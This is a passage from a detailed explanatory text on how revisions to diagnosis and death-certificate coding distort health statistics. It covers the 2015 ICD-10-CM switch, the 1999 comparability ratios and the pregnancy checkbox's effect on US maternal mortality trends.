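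Ellis and colleagues ran this regression on the insurance claims that had shown how completely doctors switched codes. The claims covered privately insured people under 65 and spanned the 96 months ending in December 2017. For each month, the team counted how many people per 10,000 enrolled had at least one diagnosis in each disease category. The enrollees' ages, sexes and insurance plans hardly changed at the switch.

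The team compared broad categories rather than single codes. It used three groupers, which are schemes or programs that collapse thousands of codes into far fewer categories:

- **WHO chapters**, such as diseases of the circulatory system. Epidemiologists use them to track broad patterns.
- **Payment categories**, called HHS-HCCs. The US health department uses them to move money between insurers in the marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act, so that insurers with sicker customers receive more.
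- **Research categories**, called AHRQ-CCS, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Researchers, insurers and surveillance systems use them.

All three had updated their categories to accept ICD-10-CM codes. The team called a change large if it was at least 20% of the September 2015 rate and was statistically significant after correcting for the number of categories.

| Kind of change | WHO chapters (19) | Payment categories (127) | Research categories (282) |
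|---|---|---|---|
| Large level change in October 2015 | 0 | 20 | 46 |
| Large slope change, measured over 26 months | 0 | 12 | 27 |
| Combined change of 20% or more by December 2017 | 0 | 30 | 61 |
| Combined change of 50% or more by December 2017 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| Any significant departure from a straight line | 11 | 74 | 165 |

The research column leaves out three categories that had no patients at all under ICD-10-CM.

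The WHO chapters serve as a rough comparison. If Americans had suddenly become sicker, or doctors had begun recording far more diagnoses of every kind, some chapters should have jumped too. None did, so the large changes in the other two groupers probably came from patients moving between categories within a chapter.

The team then looked at diabetes, heart disease and pregnancy in detail. The table shows some of the payment categories, and the last column converts each percentage into a number of people.

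| Payment category | Rate per 10,000, September 2015 | Level change | Change per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.52 | +92.4% | +25.4 |
| Diabetes without complications | 116.77 | −19.1% | −22.3 |
| Heart attack | 0.88 | +131.5% | +1.2 |
| Unstable angina and other acute ischemic heart disease | 2.85 | −31.6% | −0.9 |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | 5.17 | −54.5% | −2.8 |
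| Completed pregnancy with no or minor complications | 12.40 | +2.8% | +0.3 |

### How diabetes and heart attacks changed category

Under ICD-9-CM, a doctor could record a patient's diabetes and an episode of hypoglycemia (low blood sugar) with two separate codes. The codes did not necessarily show that one condition had caused the other, so the payment grouper could count the patient under diabetes without complications. ICD-10-CM has a single code for diabetes with hypoglycemia, which the grouper assigns to a complications category. The same patient could therefore change categories without any change in illness.

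The numbers fit this explanation. Diabetes with chronic complications gained about 25 people per 10,000 in October 2015, while diabetes without complications lost about 22. By December 2017 the gain was 32 and the loss was 31. The match is only suggestive because a patient could appear in both categories. But the overall count of people with endocrine diagnoses continued on its earlier trend, and neither diabetes category in the research grouper had a large change.

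The jump in heart attacks had a different cause. Some heart attacks produce a characteristic pattern on an electrocardiogram, called ST elevation, and others don't. The payment grouper began counting the second kind as heart attacks in 2015, but the research grouper already did. The heart attack rate more than doubled in the payment grouper but didn't change meaningfully in the research grouper. Both groupers used the same patients and claims, so changes in disease or doctors' coding can't explain the difference. Many of the newly counted patients had probably come from the unstable angina category, which shrank at the same time.

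In terms of the transition matrix T, which gives the share of each old code that moves to each new one, a grouper needs two lookup tables. Let $G_{ig}$ be 1 if the grouper puts old code i in group g, and 0 otherwise, and let $H_{jg}$ do the same for new code j. If each patient has one relevant code and $p_i$ is the share of patients with old code i, the expected level change in group g is

$$\Delta_g = \sum_i p_i \left( \sum_j T_{ij} H_{jg} - G_{ig} \right)$$

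Even if every old code had one exact counterpart, so that T contained only ones and zeros, $\Delta_g$ could still be large. A group's count could change sharply because the people maintaining the grouper put a disease in that group under the old codes and in another under the new.

The maintainer can often choose $H$ to keep a count steady. Assigning diabetes with hypoglycemia to the uncomplicated category would have reduced the jump but discarded information that doctors had begun to supply. A grouper designed to track trends could reasonably make a different choice from one designed to predict costs.

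Pregnancy counts changed abruptly under both groupers, but in different categories. ICD-10-CM doubled the number of obstetric codes. The payment grouper removed some conditions, such as breech presentation and a previous caesarean, from its category for completed pregnancies with complications. The research grouper added many of the new codes to its existing categories. Its count for other complications of pregnancy rose by 66.6%, while its count for other complications of birth fell by 58.8%. A researcher could have reported a large rise or a large fall in complications, depending on the category chosen.

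### Overdoses and the choice of which fields to search

Researchers also group codes by hand when they define a condition. In *Interrupted time series analysis to evaluate the performance of drug overdose morbidity*, Yang, Pasalic and colleagues (2021) tested how much such a definition matters, using emergency department and hospital records from Kentucky, Missouri, Montana, Nevada, New Mexico and Tennessee, beginning in January 2010.

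Under ICD-9-CM, a coder could record an overdose with a diagnosis code for the drug, an external cause code for how it happened, or both. Hospitals could not bill for external cause codes. ICD-10-CM combines the drug and the intent, such as accident or self-harm, in one diagnosis code. For ICD-10-CM records, the team counted any overdose code in any field, as federal guidance recommended. For ICD-9-CM records, it tried three definitions:

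1. The narrow definition required an overdose diagnosis in the first diagnosis field or an overdose code as the first external cause.
2. The middle definition also accepted an overdose code in any external cause field.
3. The broad definition accepted any overdose code in any field.

Suppose a hospital admits someone with pneumonia and lists an opioid overdose as the fifth diagnosis. If no external cause code records the overdose, the narrow definition misses this patient in September 2015, but the ICD-10-CM definition counts an identical patient in October. The next table gives the level changes for opioid overdoses, in cases per 100,000 residents per month. An asterisk marks a change that the team could not distinguish from zero.

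| State | Emergency visits, narrow | Emergency visits, broad | Hospital stays, narrow | Hospital stays, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 5.08 | 4.71 | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| Missouri | 1.38 | 1.10 | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| Montana | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.29* |
| Nevada | 0.86 | 0.27* | 1.17 | 0.55 |
| New Mexico | 1.20 | −0.06* | 1.44 | 0.76 |
| Tennessee | 1.48 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.64 |

For hospital stays, matching the search rules removed roughly half the jump in every state, so that half came from the researchers' own counting rule. Nine of the 12 series still had a significant jump under the broad definition. This may be because some hospitals had often left out the optional external cause codes, so ICD-9-CM records missed overdoses that the new diagnosis codes captured.

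Some of the remaining rise may have been real, because fentanyl was spreading in these years and Yang and colleagues did not control for it. In Kentucky, the model's estimates imply that emergency visits for opioid overdoses rose by about 80% at the switch even under the broad definition. The choice of fields made little difference there, so the rise must have come from the codes, drug use or both.

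The results for all drug overdoses were less consistent. Four states had no significant level change in emergency visits under any definition. In New Mexico, the broad definition showed a significant drop that the other two did not, and the team could not explain it. The starting counts also varied less by definition, with the broad one giving at most 5.9% more hospital stays than the narrow one in January 2010, compared with up to 61.3% more for opioid overdoses.

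A mismatch can also lower a count. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which hospital stays for opioid overdose fell by 10.2% and 12.4% between the third and fourth quarters of 2015. Both studies included self-harm and assault under the old codes but left them out under the new ones.

### Injury causes and a one-month dip

External cause codes also describe falls, crashes, assaults and other causes of injury. Slavova, Costich and colleagues (2018), in *Interrupted time series design*, studied Kentucky hospital stays for injury from January 2012 to December 2017. They first checked how many injury records had an external cause code, since Kentucky did not require one.

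The share fell from 91.7% in September 2015 to 83.7% in October, then returned to 91.6% in November. A standard regression estimated a lasting drop of about 1.5 percentage points. When the team removed October and refitted the model, the level change was no longer significant. The original fit had spread October's drop over the next two years because the model allowed only for a permanent shift.

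Records can also deteriorate without any revision. In the spring of 2013, the share of injury records with a cause code at one large Kentucky hospital was about 50%, down from above 95%. That drop and smaller ones at three other hospitals lowered the state's figure by about 10 percentage points. The team gave those months their own term in the regression to keep them from distorting the trend.

The recovery after October 2015 was slower in some places than in others. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition* examined adults aged 19 to 44 in 12 states and found a 3.7% drop in the completeness of external cause coding in the month of the switch. Unlike the drop in Kentucky, this one remained when the researchers excluded October.

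Most of Kentucky's other sudden changes had explanations in the new rules:

- The share of injuries coded as unintentional rose by 3.34 percentage points, and the share of undetermined intent fell by 3.39. New guidelines told coders to record an injury as accidental if the intent was unknown or unspecified.
- Hospital stays for poisoning rose by 1.29 per 100,000 residents a month. ICD-10-CM identifies poisonings by diagnosis codes, which hospitals need for payment, instead of optional external cause codes.
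- Injuries from being struck by or against something rose by 0.53 per 100,000. ICD-10-CM introduced codes for colliding with a stationary object, an event that coders had previously recorded among falls.

ICD-10-CM had no dedicated code for overexertion injuries until October 2016, a year after it took effect. The injury reporting framework grouped these injuries with slips and stumbles without a fall, so a chart would have shown a temporary sharp drop in overexertion injuries instead of a gap. The team left this group out of its trend analysis.

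### Opioid diagnoses without an earlier code

ICD-10-CM added codes for long-term use of opioid painkillers and for unspecified opioid use, which had no ICD-9-CM equivalents. *Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome and Maternal Opioid-Related Diagnoses* (Ko, Hirai and colleagues) examined how these codes affected counts of opioid-related diagnoses among women giving birth. It used a national sample representing 18.8 million birth and delivery stays from 2013 to 2017. The results are rate ratios, where 1 means no sudden change at the switch to ICD-10-CM.

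| What the researchers counted under ICD-10-CM | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawal in newborns | 0.99 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Maternal opioid use disorder | 0.89 | 0.80–0.98 |
| Opioid use disorder or long-term opioid use | 0.98 | 0.89–1.09 |
| Opioid use disorder, long-term use or unspecified use | 1.20 | 1.09–1.32 |

Opioid use disorder alone, the closest match to the old definition, fell by 11%. Coding guidance reserves the long-term use code for patients taking opioids to treat a continuing condition, but an earlier study of insurance claims had found doctors using it for opioid use disorder. Some women who would previously have been recorded as dependent may have received this new code instead. Adding the long-term use code to the definition made the drop disappear, and adding unspecified use produced a 20% rise.

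Choosing the second definition of the mothers' diagnoses because its ratio is close to 1 assumes that the true rate did not change in October 2015. A ratio close to 1 also doesn't show that the same women are in the category before and after. The long-term use code could include some women who would have had a dependence code and others who would have had no opioid code, and the gains and losses could happen to cancel out. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm whether the old and new codes identify the same cases.

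The newborn count is more reassuring, partly because the old and new codes describe much the same condition. But ICD-10-CM has a separate code for withdrawal caused by medical treatment. Under ICD-9-CM, the researchers had to exclude possible cases themselves.

### Why slopes changed too

Ellis and colleagues found that some of the more specific codes were rare in 2015 and 2016 and became common only in 2017. These included many new codes for preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, and codes for diabetes caused by drugs or chemicals. If coders had learned the new codes at once, the revision should have caused mostly level changes. The payment category for diabetes with acute complications had no significant jump in October 2015, but its changed slope had added 24.4% by December 2017, partly because coders increasingly used the codes for drug-induced diabetes.

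Payment can also encourage more specific coding. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover over half the people enrolled in Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* explains that the government pays insurers more for patients with more severe documented illness, so insurers gain by submitting more of the diagnoses that raise payment. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* cites an estimate that intensive coding leads the government to overpay by about $40 billion a year. That estimate covers all intensive coding, not only the use of more specific codes.

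This incentive was weaker in the claims that Ellis and colleagues studied, because employers' insurance plans rarely receive payments adjusted for disease. The slopes they found are therefore better evidence of learning than of a response to payment, although many institutions encourage doctors to document complex cases fully regardless of the plan. The effects of learning and payment would be harder to separate in Medicare Advantage, where insurers have a financial reason to help their doctors learn.

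The codes also kept changing. In October 2020, a single code for poisoning by synthetic opioids became three, including one for fentanyl, according to *Analysis of trends and usage of ICD-10-CM discharge diagnosis codes for poisonings* (Casillas, Scholl and colleagues, 2022). A chart of emergency visits with the fentanyl code would begin that month, years after fentanyl had become a major cause of overdose. Casillas, Scholl and colleagues found the new fentanyl code in 76% of visits for synthetic opioid overdose.

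A trend can change around the time of a code revision for reasons unrelated to the codes. In Kentucky, the share of injury stays coded as assault began to rise after October 2015, although the new rules gave no reason to expect this. Slavova and colleagues tried other dates for the break and found that March 2015 fitted the assault counts best. Kentucky's homicide rate, based on death certificates that the 2015 switch did not affect, also rose from 4.6 per 100,000 in 2014 to 6.9 in 2016. The increase in assaults was probably real, but an analyst who tested only October 2015 for a break would have attributed it to the revision.

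### Payment models fitted to the old codes

Medicare Advantage calculates payments with a model that predicts a patient's medical spending from diagnosis categories. Each category has a weight, estimated from patients in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The switch to ICD-10-CM was an input-side revision for this model because it changed the diagnosis codes the model uses but not the meaning of the spending the model predicts.

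The model in use in 2023 was fitted to diagnoses from 2014 and spending from 2015, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2024 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2023). Its categories were therefore built on ICD-9-CM codes, but insurers had been submitting ICD-10-CM codes since October 2015. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2023), CMS mapped the new codes to the old categories "while it waited for ICD-10 coding practices to stabilize".

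Suppose 100 patients are in a category for complicated diabetes, and each costs $4,000 a year more than a similar patient without diabetes. A payment model fitted to their data gives the category a weight of $4,000. A revision then moves 92 milder cases into the category, each costing only $1,500 extra. At the old weight, the payments for these 192 patients total $768,000, but their true extra cost is $538,000. The payments are 43% too high because the weight was estimated before the milder cases were added.

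Who gains or loses depends on the payment scheme. Ellis and colleagues point out that the Affordable Care Act marketplaces redistribute a fixed amount among insurers in a region. An inflated category there moves money between insurers, whereas in Medicare Advantage it can raise the government's total bill.

CMS partly compensates by dividing every patient's score by a normalization factor, which tracks the average score in traditional Medicare. For 2024 the factor for the old model was 1.146, so CMS expected average scores to be 14.6% above their 2015 base. Changes in coding are only one possible reason for the rise. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the relative weights, so an insurer with many patients in an inflated category would still benefit.

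For 2024 CMS introduced a model fitted to diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, with categories rebuilt from ICD-10-CM codes. The number of payment categories rose from 86 to 115, but CMS removed 2,236 codes and added 209, so the number that count towards payment fell from 9,797 to 7,770. It attributed 2,161 of the removals to the clinical update for ICD-10 and the other 75 to concerns about discretionary coding. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) on the Medicare Advantage 2024 Advance Notice* (2023) gives as a reason that some of the finer codes do not predict higher costs. More than 300 diabetes codes and 350 depression codes still counted.

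CMS ran the same recent diagnoses through both models. Average risk scores in Medicare Advantage rose 5.0% a year under the old model, compared with 3.3% under the new one. The apparent growth in illness therefore depends partly on the model, but the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the codes, because CMS also updated the data and removed some discretionary diagnoses. Insurers may also adapt to the new model. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, January 2026) lists their response as a subject for further research.

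An October 2022 update to ICD-10-CM divided dementia by severity and retired some earlier codes. The software for the rebuilt payment categories does not recognise the retired codes, which is a problem for anyone studying older records. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* added them by hand to avoid undercounting dementia before the update.

CMS phased in the new model over three years. It contributed 33% of each patient's score in 2024, and the agency planned to raise this to 67% in 2025 and 100% in 2026, more than ten years after the codes changed.

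## Death statistics: the 1999 change of cause-of-death codes and the pregnancy checkbox

When death statistics moved to ICD-10 in 1999, NCHS could measure the effect of the new codes directly by coding deaths from an earlier year under both the old and new systems. Researchers studying the 2015 switch had to infer its effect from breaks in monthly counts.

In 2003, a new standard death certificate added a checkbox for whether a woman who had died was pregnant or had recently been pregnant. States adopted the certificate one by one until 2017. Recorded maternal deaths rose over the same years, and researchers still disagree about how much of the rise was real.

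### How coders choose one cause of death

In Part I of an American death certificate, the doctor lists the chain of conditions that led to death, with the final condition on the top line and the one that started the chain at the bottom. Part II lists other contributing conditions. NCHS then picks a single underlying cause, mostly by software. This is usually the condition on the lowest completed line of Part I, but doctors sometimes write the chain in reverse or attribute the death to cardiac arrest, so WHO publishes rules for selecting a different cause.

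ICD-10 changed some of these rules as well as the codes. Under one rule, if the selected condition is obviously a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate, the coder must choose that other condition. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. Suppose a woman has a stroke, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies, and her doctor lists both conditions. Her death could be counted as a pneumonia death under ICD-9, but it is counted as a stroke death under ICD-10.

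The new category depends on everything the doctor wrote, so NCHS could not have predicted it from a crosswalk between codes and had to process the full death certificates again.

### Coding the 1996 deaths twice

*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes how NCHS used ICD-10 to recode deaths from 1996 that it had already coded under ICD-9. NCHS ran the same input files through ICD-10 versions of two programs, one that turns the conditions on a certificate into codes and one that selects the underlying cause.

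The software rejected about 20% of the records, more than 450,000, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of them by hand. The team also removed about 40,000 records whose original cause of death was pending investigation or later proved wrong. NCHS had corrected the ICD-9 code for these deaths but not the input file, so a murder first recorded as "pending" would have looked like a change in coding. That left 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the year's total.

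The sample was not random, because the software routinely rejects records of certain kinds of death, including maternal deaths and complications of surgery. The team argued that the ratios should still be sound for most causes, because they depend on how the deaths in an old category divide among the new ones, and that division is probably similar for rejected and accepted records. The team published no ratio for causes with fewer than half their deaths in the file.

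The comparison also needed the same categories on both sides. The old published list combined accidents with the adverse effects of medical care, while the new one separated them. Comparing the published tables would have mixed the effects of this regrouping with those of the coding change, much as the payment grouper did for heart attacks. The team therefore worked out which ICD-9 codes belonged under each of the 113 causes on the new list.

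NCHS later coded almost all the remaining records. The public file that Miniño and Anderson describe in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* has 2,318,212 deaths, and only 0.9% lack an ICD-10 code. Because the file contains individual records, a researcher can calculate the full transition matrix T from it as well as the ratios.

### The comparability ratio and its standard error

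The comparability ratio for cause i is the number of deaths coded to it under ICD-10 divided by the number under ICD-9, with both counts taken from the same certificates:

$$C_i = \frac{D_{i,\text{ICD-10}}}{D_{i,\text{ICD-9}}}$$

For septicemia (blood poisoning), the counts were 21,258 and 17,791, so the ratio is 1.1949.

The standard error has to allow for the fact that many deaths appear in both counts. Anderson and colleagues treated the file as a simple random sample and used a first-order Taylor approximation. Let s be the number of deaths that stayed in the category, g the number that joined it and l the number that left. The ratio is (s + g)/(s + l), and the approximation works out to

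$$SE(C) \approx \frac{\sqrt{g + C^2 l + (1-C)^2 s}}{s + l}$$

The standard error also indicates how many deaths moved into or out of a category. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both versions, so its ratio is exactly 1, yet its standard error is 0.0022. When C is 1, the standard error is the square root of g + l, divided by 9,521, so about 440 deaths must have changed category, about 220 in each direction. Anencephaly, a fatal birth defect, had 299 infant deaths under both versions and a standard error of zero, so the same infants were in the category under both versions.

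### Which causes moved

The deaths and standard errors below come from Anderson and colleagues, and the final ratios from CDC.

| Cause of death | ICD-9 deaths | ICD-10 deaths | Preliminary ratio (standard error) | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 (0.0018) | 0.6974 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 (0.0071) | 1.5812 |
| Kidney disease (nephritis and related conditions) | 20,242 | 24,939 | 1.2320 (0.0044) | 1.2555 |
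| Septicemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 (0.0042) | Not listed |
| Stroke and related diseases | 129,640 | 137,264 | 1.0588 (0.0008) | 1.0502 |
| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.9858 (0.0002) | 0.9852 |
| Cancer | 461,544 | 464,688 | 1.0068 (0.0002) | 1.0093 |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.9962 (0.0005) | 1.0022 |
| Homicide | 12,308 | 12,287 | 0.9983 (0.0006) | 1.0020 |

Many of the deaths no longer coded as pneumonia were coded as heart disease, stroke, cancer or septicemia instead. The septicemia category also grew because ICD-10 moved septic shock there from a chapter for vague symptoms. The kidney disease category grew mainly because end-stage renal disease had previously been classified with unspecified kidney disorders.

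Recorded deaths from Alzheimer's disease rose under ICD-10 because the two revisions treat the wording of the diagnosis differently. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis, so a death from "Alzheimer's-type dementia" was coded as presenile dementia, while ICD-10 accepts any mention of Alzheimer's. About 95% of the increase came from deaths that ICD-9 had coded as presenile dementia. Reranking the leading causes of death for 1996 under ICD-10 moved Alzheimer's disease into the top ten, in eighth place, and moved chronic liver disease out.

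Of the eight causes with both preliminary and final ratios, only influenza and pneumonia has a final ratio inside its preliminary 95% confidence interval. The differences are mostly small, but the standard errors understated the uncertainty. They covered only chance variation in a random sample, and the missing fifth of the records was not missing at random. Software fixes may also have contributed to the differences.

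Comparability ratios can include software errors, such as mistakes in decision tables that sent some deaths from viral hepatitis and tuberculosis to categories for late effects. National conventions also affect the ratios. The preliminary ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.8527 because ICD-10 coders could no longer assume that a crash on a highway involved a motor vehicle. NCHS decided to keep that assumption for American data, and the ratio rose to 0.9754.

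### Correcting a trend with a ratio

In 1998, the last year of ICD-9, the United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia. Preliminary figures for 1999 showed 63,686, a fall of 30.7%. To compare the two years, an analyst multiplies the 1998 count by the ratio:

$$91{,}871 \times 0.6982 \approx 64{,}144$$

The fall from 64,144 to 63,686 is 0.7%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the new rules. The remaining difference of 458 deaths could easily be chance. NCHS's error formula, which combines chance variation in both years with the error in the ratio, gives a standard error of about 370 for these counts. The age-adjusted death rate fell by 2.9%, compared with 32.1% without the correction.

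### When a ratio goes out of date

The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was already out of date by the time anyone needed it. Nearly all presenile dementia deaths moved to Alzheimer's disease under ICD-10, so adding the two ICD-9 counts gives a rough ICD-10 count for each year:

| Deaths under ICD-9 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 21,397 | 22,475 | 22,725 |
| Presenile dementia | 11,877 | 13,622 | 15,672 |
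| Approximate ratio | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.69 |

The rules for moving deaths between the versions did not change, but doctors reported Alzheimer's-type dementia more often each year, so the category that would move contained more deaths. In the transition matrix notation, $T$ stayed the same and the old shares $p_i$ changed. Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9.

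An analyst who applied the 1996 ratio to the 1998 count would get about 35,300 deaths, while adding the categories gives about 38,400. Comparing the smaller figure with 1999 would show a false increase of about 9%. Kidney disease had the same problem on a smaller scale. Reports of end-stage renal disease grew by about 1,900 deaths between 1996 and 1999, enough to raise the kidney disease ratio from 1.23 to about 1.3.

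A ratio therefore stays valid only while the categories that feed into a cause keep roughly the same proportions. That assumption is safer for homicide, where almost no deaths changed category, than for a diagnosis that doctors are still learning to report.

Dual coding also helped explain an apparent rise in maternal deaths. Kusnoor and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% increase between 1998 and 1999, partly because coders had begun to count more deaths from illnesses that pregnancy had aggravated. The increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers applied the final ratio for pregnancy and childbirth, 1.1404.

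### A new question on the death certificate

WHO defines a maternal death as one that occurs during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause related to the pregnancy or its management. The definition excludes accidental deaths. The maternal mortality rate is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births.

A doctor who certifies a death from heart failure may not mention that the woman gave birth three weeks earlier. Studies from before 2000 suggested that official statistics missed many maternal deaths for this reason. The 2003 death certificate therefore added checkboxes for whether a woman was pregnant when she died, within the previous 42 days, or between 43 days and a year before.

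The pregnancy checkbox changed the evidence that coders used to assign ICD codes, but not the codes themselves. Each state issues its own death certificates and chose when to adopt the new form. Some states had already asked a pregnancy question, and California used a different one that covered the past 12 months. NCHS stopped publishing a national maternal mortality rate after 2007 because it could not make the states' data comparable.

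### How staggered adoption creates a false trend

Let $r_0$ be the rate that a state records without the checkbox and $r_1$ the rate with it. If a share $s_t$ of the country's births are in states that have the checkbox in year t, the national rate is

$$R_t = r_0 + s_t\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Imagine 15 states with equal numbers of births, each recording 10 maternal deaths per 100,000 births without the checkbox and 20 with it. One state adopts the form each year from 2003 to 2017:

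| Year | States with the checkbox | National rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2007 | 5 | 13.3 |
| 2012 | 10 | 16.7 |
| 2017 | 15 | 20.0 |

The national rate doubles along a straight line, although each state's rate is flat except for one obvious jump. An interrupted time series of the national figures would show a change in slope in 2003 and hardly any change in level, which is easy to mistake for a real change in health. *Maternal mortality statistics*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, quotes an explanation that the actual American trend is mainly a product of this 14-year rollout.

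The solution is to align the states by the year they adopted the form instead of by calendar year. Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020) did this at NCHS in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, comparing each state's maternal mortality rate just before and just after adoption. This was possible because states adopted the form on different dates, whereas the 2015 switch happened everywhere at once. The checkbox added an average of 9.6 deaths per 100,000 births to the recorded rate (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 10.6).

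The team then used its model to estimate the national rate under two imaginary histories:

| | 1999 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| No state ever adopts the checkbox | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Every state has the checkbox from 1999 | 21.2 | 23.5 |

After the team adjusted for age, race and state, neither history showed a statistically significant trend. Without those adjustments, both rose by a small but significant amount each year, 0.12 and 0.22 deaths per 100,000 births. So the checkbox explains most of the apparent doubling, but the conclusion that nothing else changed depends on the adjustments. Adjusting for age matters because maternal death is more common at older ages, so the national rate can rise when more women give birth later in life.

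The method assumes that nothing else changed when a state adopted the new form. Rossen and colleagues tested this with deaths from accidents, suicide, homicide, overdose and unknown causes. When states adopted the form, the share of deaths from these causes fell by 0.53 percentage points among women aged 15 to 44, which suggests that coders had begun to count a few of these deaths as maternal. The share should have stayed the same among girls under 10 and women aged 55 to 59, for whom coders ignore the checkbox, but it rose by 0.21 points. Something else, perhaps electronic registration, may have changed along with the form.

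The checkbox's effect also varied too much for a single national correction. It raised the recorded maternal death rate by 19.6 per 100,000 births for non-Hispanic Black women and by 8.6 for non-Hispanic white women. The increase was larger after 2011, when NCHS took over cause-of-death coding. The rate fell in Maryland, which already had a pregnancy question.

### Why the errors concentrated among older women

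For women aged 40 and over, the checkbox added 145.3 deaths per 100,000 births, compared with 6.0 for women aged 30 to 34. The likely explanation is that people sometimes tick the wrong box. Even if they do so equally often at every age, the effect on the rate is far larger for older women, who have more deaths and fewer births. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| | Women aged 25–29 | Women aged 40 and over |
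|---|---|---|
| Births | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths from all causes | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Boxes ticked by mistake (0.5% of deaths) | 30 | 100 |
| False maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 3 | 100 |

Rossen and colleagues looked for wrongly ticked pregnancy boxes on the death certificates of girls aged 10 or under and women aged 55 or over, who are very unlikely to have been pregnant. In the 13 jurisdictions with the most errors, the box was ticked on between 0.05% and 0.34% of these certificates. They also cite a Texas review of 147 deaths coded as maternal. There was no evidence of pregnancy within 42 days of death in about half of these cases, and in 67% of those involving women aged 35 and over.

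The causes of death support the same conclusion. The checkbox added 5.6 deaths per 100,000 births to vague categories such as "other specified pregnancy-related conditions", more than half of its total effect. Coders cannot tell from a ticked box what went wrong in the pregnancy. The checkbox added less than 0.5 to deaths from complications of labour and delivery, which doctors would normally describe, and those deaths declined between 1999 and 2017 in both imaginary histories.

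### The 2018 coding rule

NCHS resumed publishing a national rate with the 2018 data, under a new rule. For women aged 45 and over, it now ignores the checkbox and counts a death as maternal only if the certifier wrote about the pregnancy in the cause-of-death section. It still accepts the checkbox for younger women.

Hoyert and Miniño, in *Maternal mortality in the United States*, report 658 maternal deaths in 2018 under this method, or 17.4 per 100,000 births. The 2017 rate, under the old rule, was 21.6. Much of the apparent 19% fall could be due to the new rule. Deaths of women aged 40 to 44 still count as maternal if the pregnancy box was ticked by mistake.

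NCHS also coded some recent deaths as if the checkbox did not exist, which is a kind of dual coding. With the checkbox, the maternal mortality rates for 2015 and 2016 were 20.9 and 21.8, and without it the rate was 8.7 in both years (Medical Xpress, 2020). According to a summary by the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2020), NCHS concluded that most of the increase came from changes in reporting and that the comparable rate had not changed significantly since 1999.

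Dual coding is less reliable here than it was for the 1996 deaths. Rossen and colleagues' model estimated the rates without a checkbox at 11.7 and 12.2 in those years, well above 8.7. They suggest that certifiers who have ticked a box may no longer write about the pregnancy. If so, removing the checkbox from a 2016 record does not recreate what the doctor would have written on the old form. In 1996 the doctors had finished writing before anyone applied the new codes, so both sets of codes were based on the same evidence.

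NCHS's *Implementation of New Coding Methods* raises the possibility of catching errors earlier with pop-up prompts for physicians to check doubtful entries. This would require changes to electronic death registration systems.

### The continuing dispute

Estimates of how much of the rise was an artifact differ widely. Rossen and colleagues cite one study that compared 23 states that had adopted the checkbox with 11 that had not, and attributed 90% of the increase between 1998–2002 and 2008–2012 to the checkbox. Another study they cite looked only at the 36 states that had adopted the new certificate by 2012, and attributed 31% of the increase between 1997 and 2012 to the certificate. A third study left out California and Texas, corrected the earlier rates for the missing checkbox and still found a rise of nearly 30% between 2000 and 2014.

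More recent work also leaves the trend uncertain. Axios' *Maternal death rates may be sharply overstated* (2024) covers a study in the *American Journal of Obstetrics & Gynecology* that found steady maternal mortality from 1999 to 2021, at a level in line with other developed countries. The study counted a death only if pregnancy appeared among the causes on the certificate, so a ticked box alone was not enough. This removes many false cases but is open to the same objection as NCHS's recoding: if certifiers gradually stopped writing about pregnancy, the method would miss more deaths in later years, and the rate could look steady even if it had risen.

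In 2025, Robin Park of the University of Oxford and colleagues used the staggered dates to compare changes in reported maternal death rates in states that had adopted the checkbox with changes in states that had not yet done so. According to HealthDay's *Pregnancy checkbox on death certificates tied to increase in reported rates*, the checkbox added 6.78 reported maternal deaths per 100,000 births, or 66% of the rise from 2000 to 2019. Their analysis covered ages 15 to 44, which leaves out some of the women whose death certificates had the most errors and may be why the estimate is below Rossen and colleagues' 9.6.

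ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, quotes Park in *Pregnancy checkbox on death certificates changed rate of maternal deaths, data shows* as saying that the adjusted rate had been "relatively constant since 2000". But if 6.78 deaths per 100,000 births is 66% of the rise, about 3.5 per 100,000 remain unexplained. That is a substantial increase if the rate began near 10.

The other side of the dispute is how many deaths the old certificates missed. Rossen and colleagues correct a recorded rate for both kinds of error:

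$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{recorded rate} \times \frac{\text{share of recorded maternal deaths that are genuine}}{\text{share of genuine maternal deaths that get recorded}}$$

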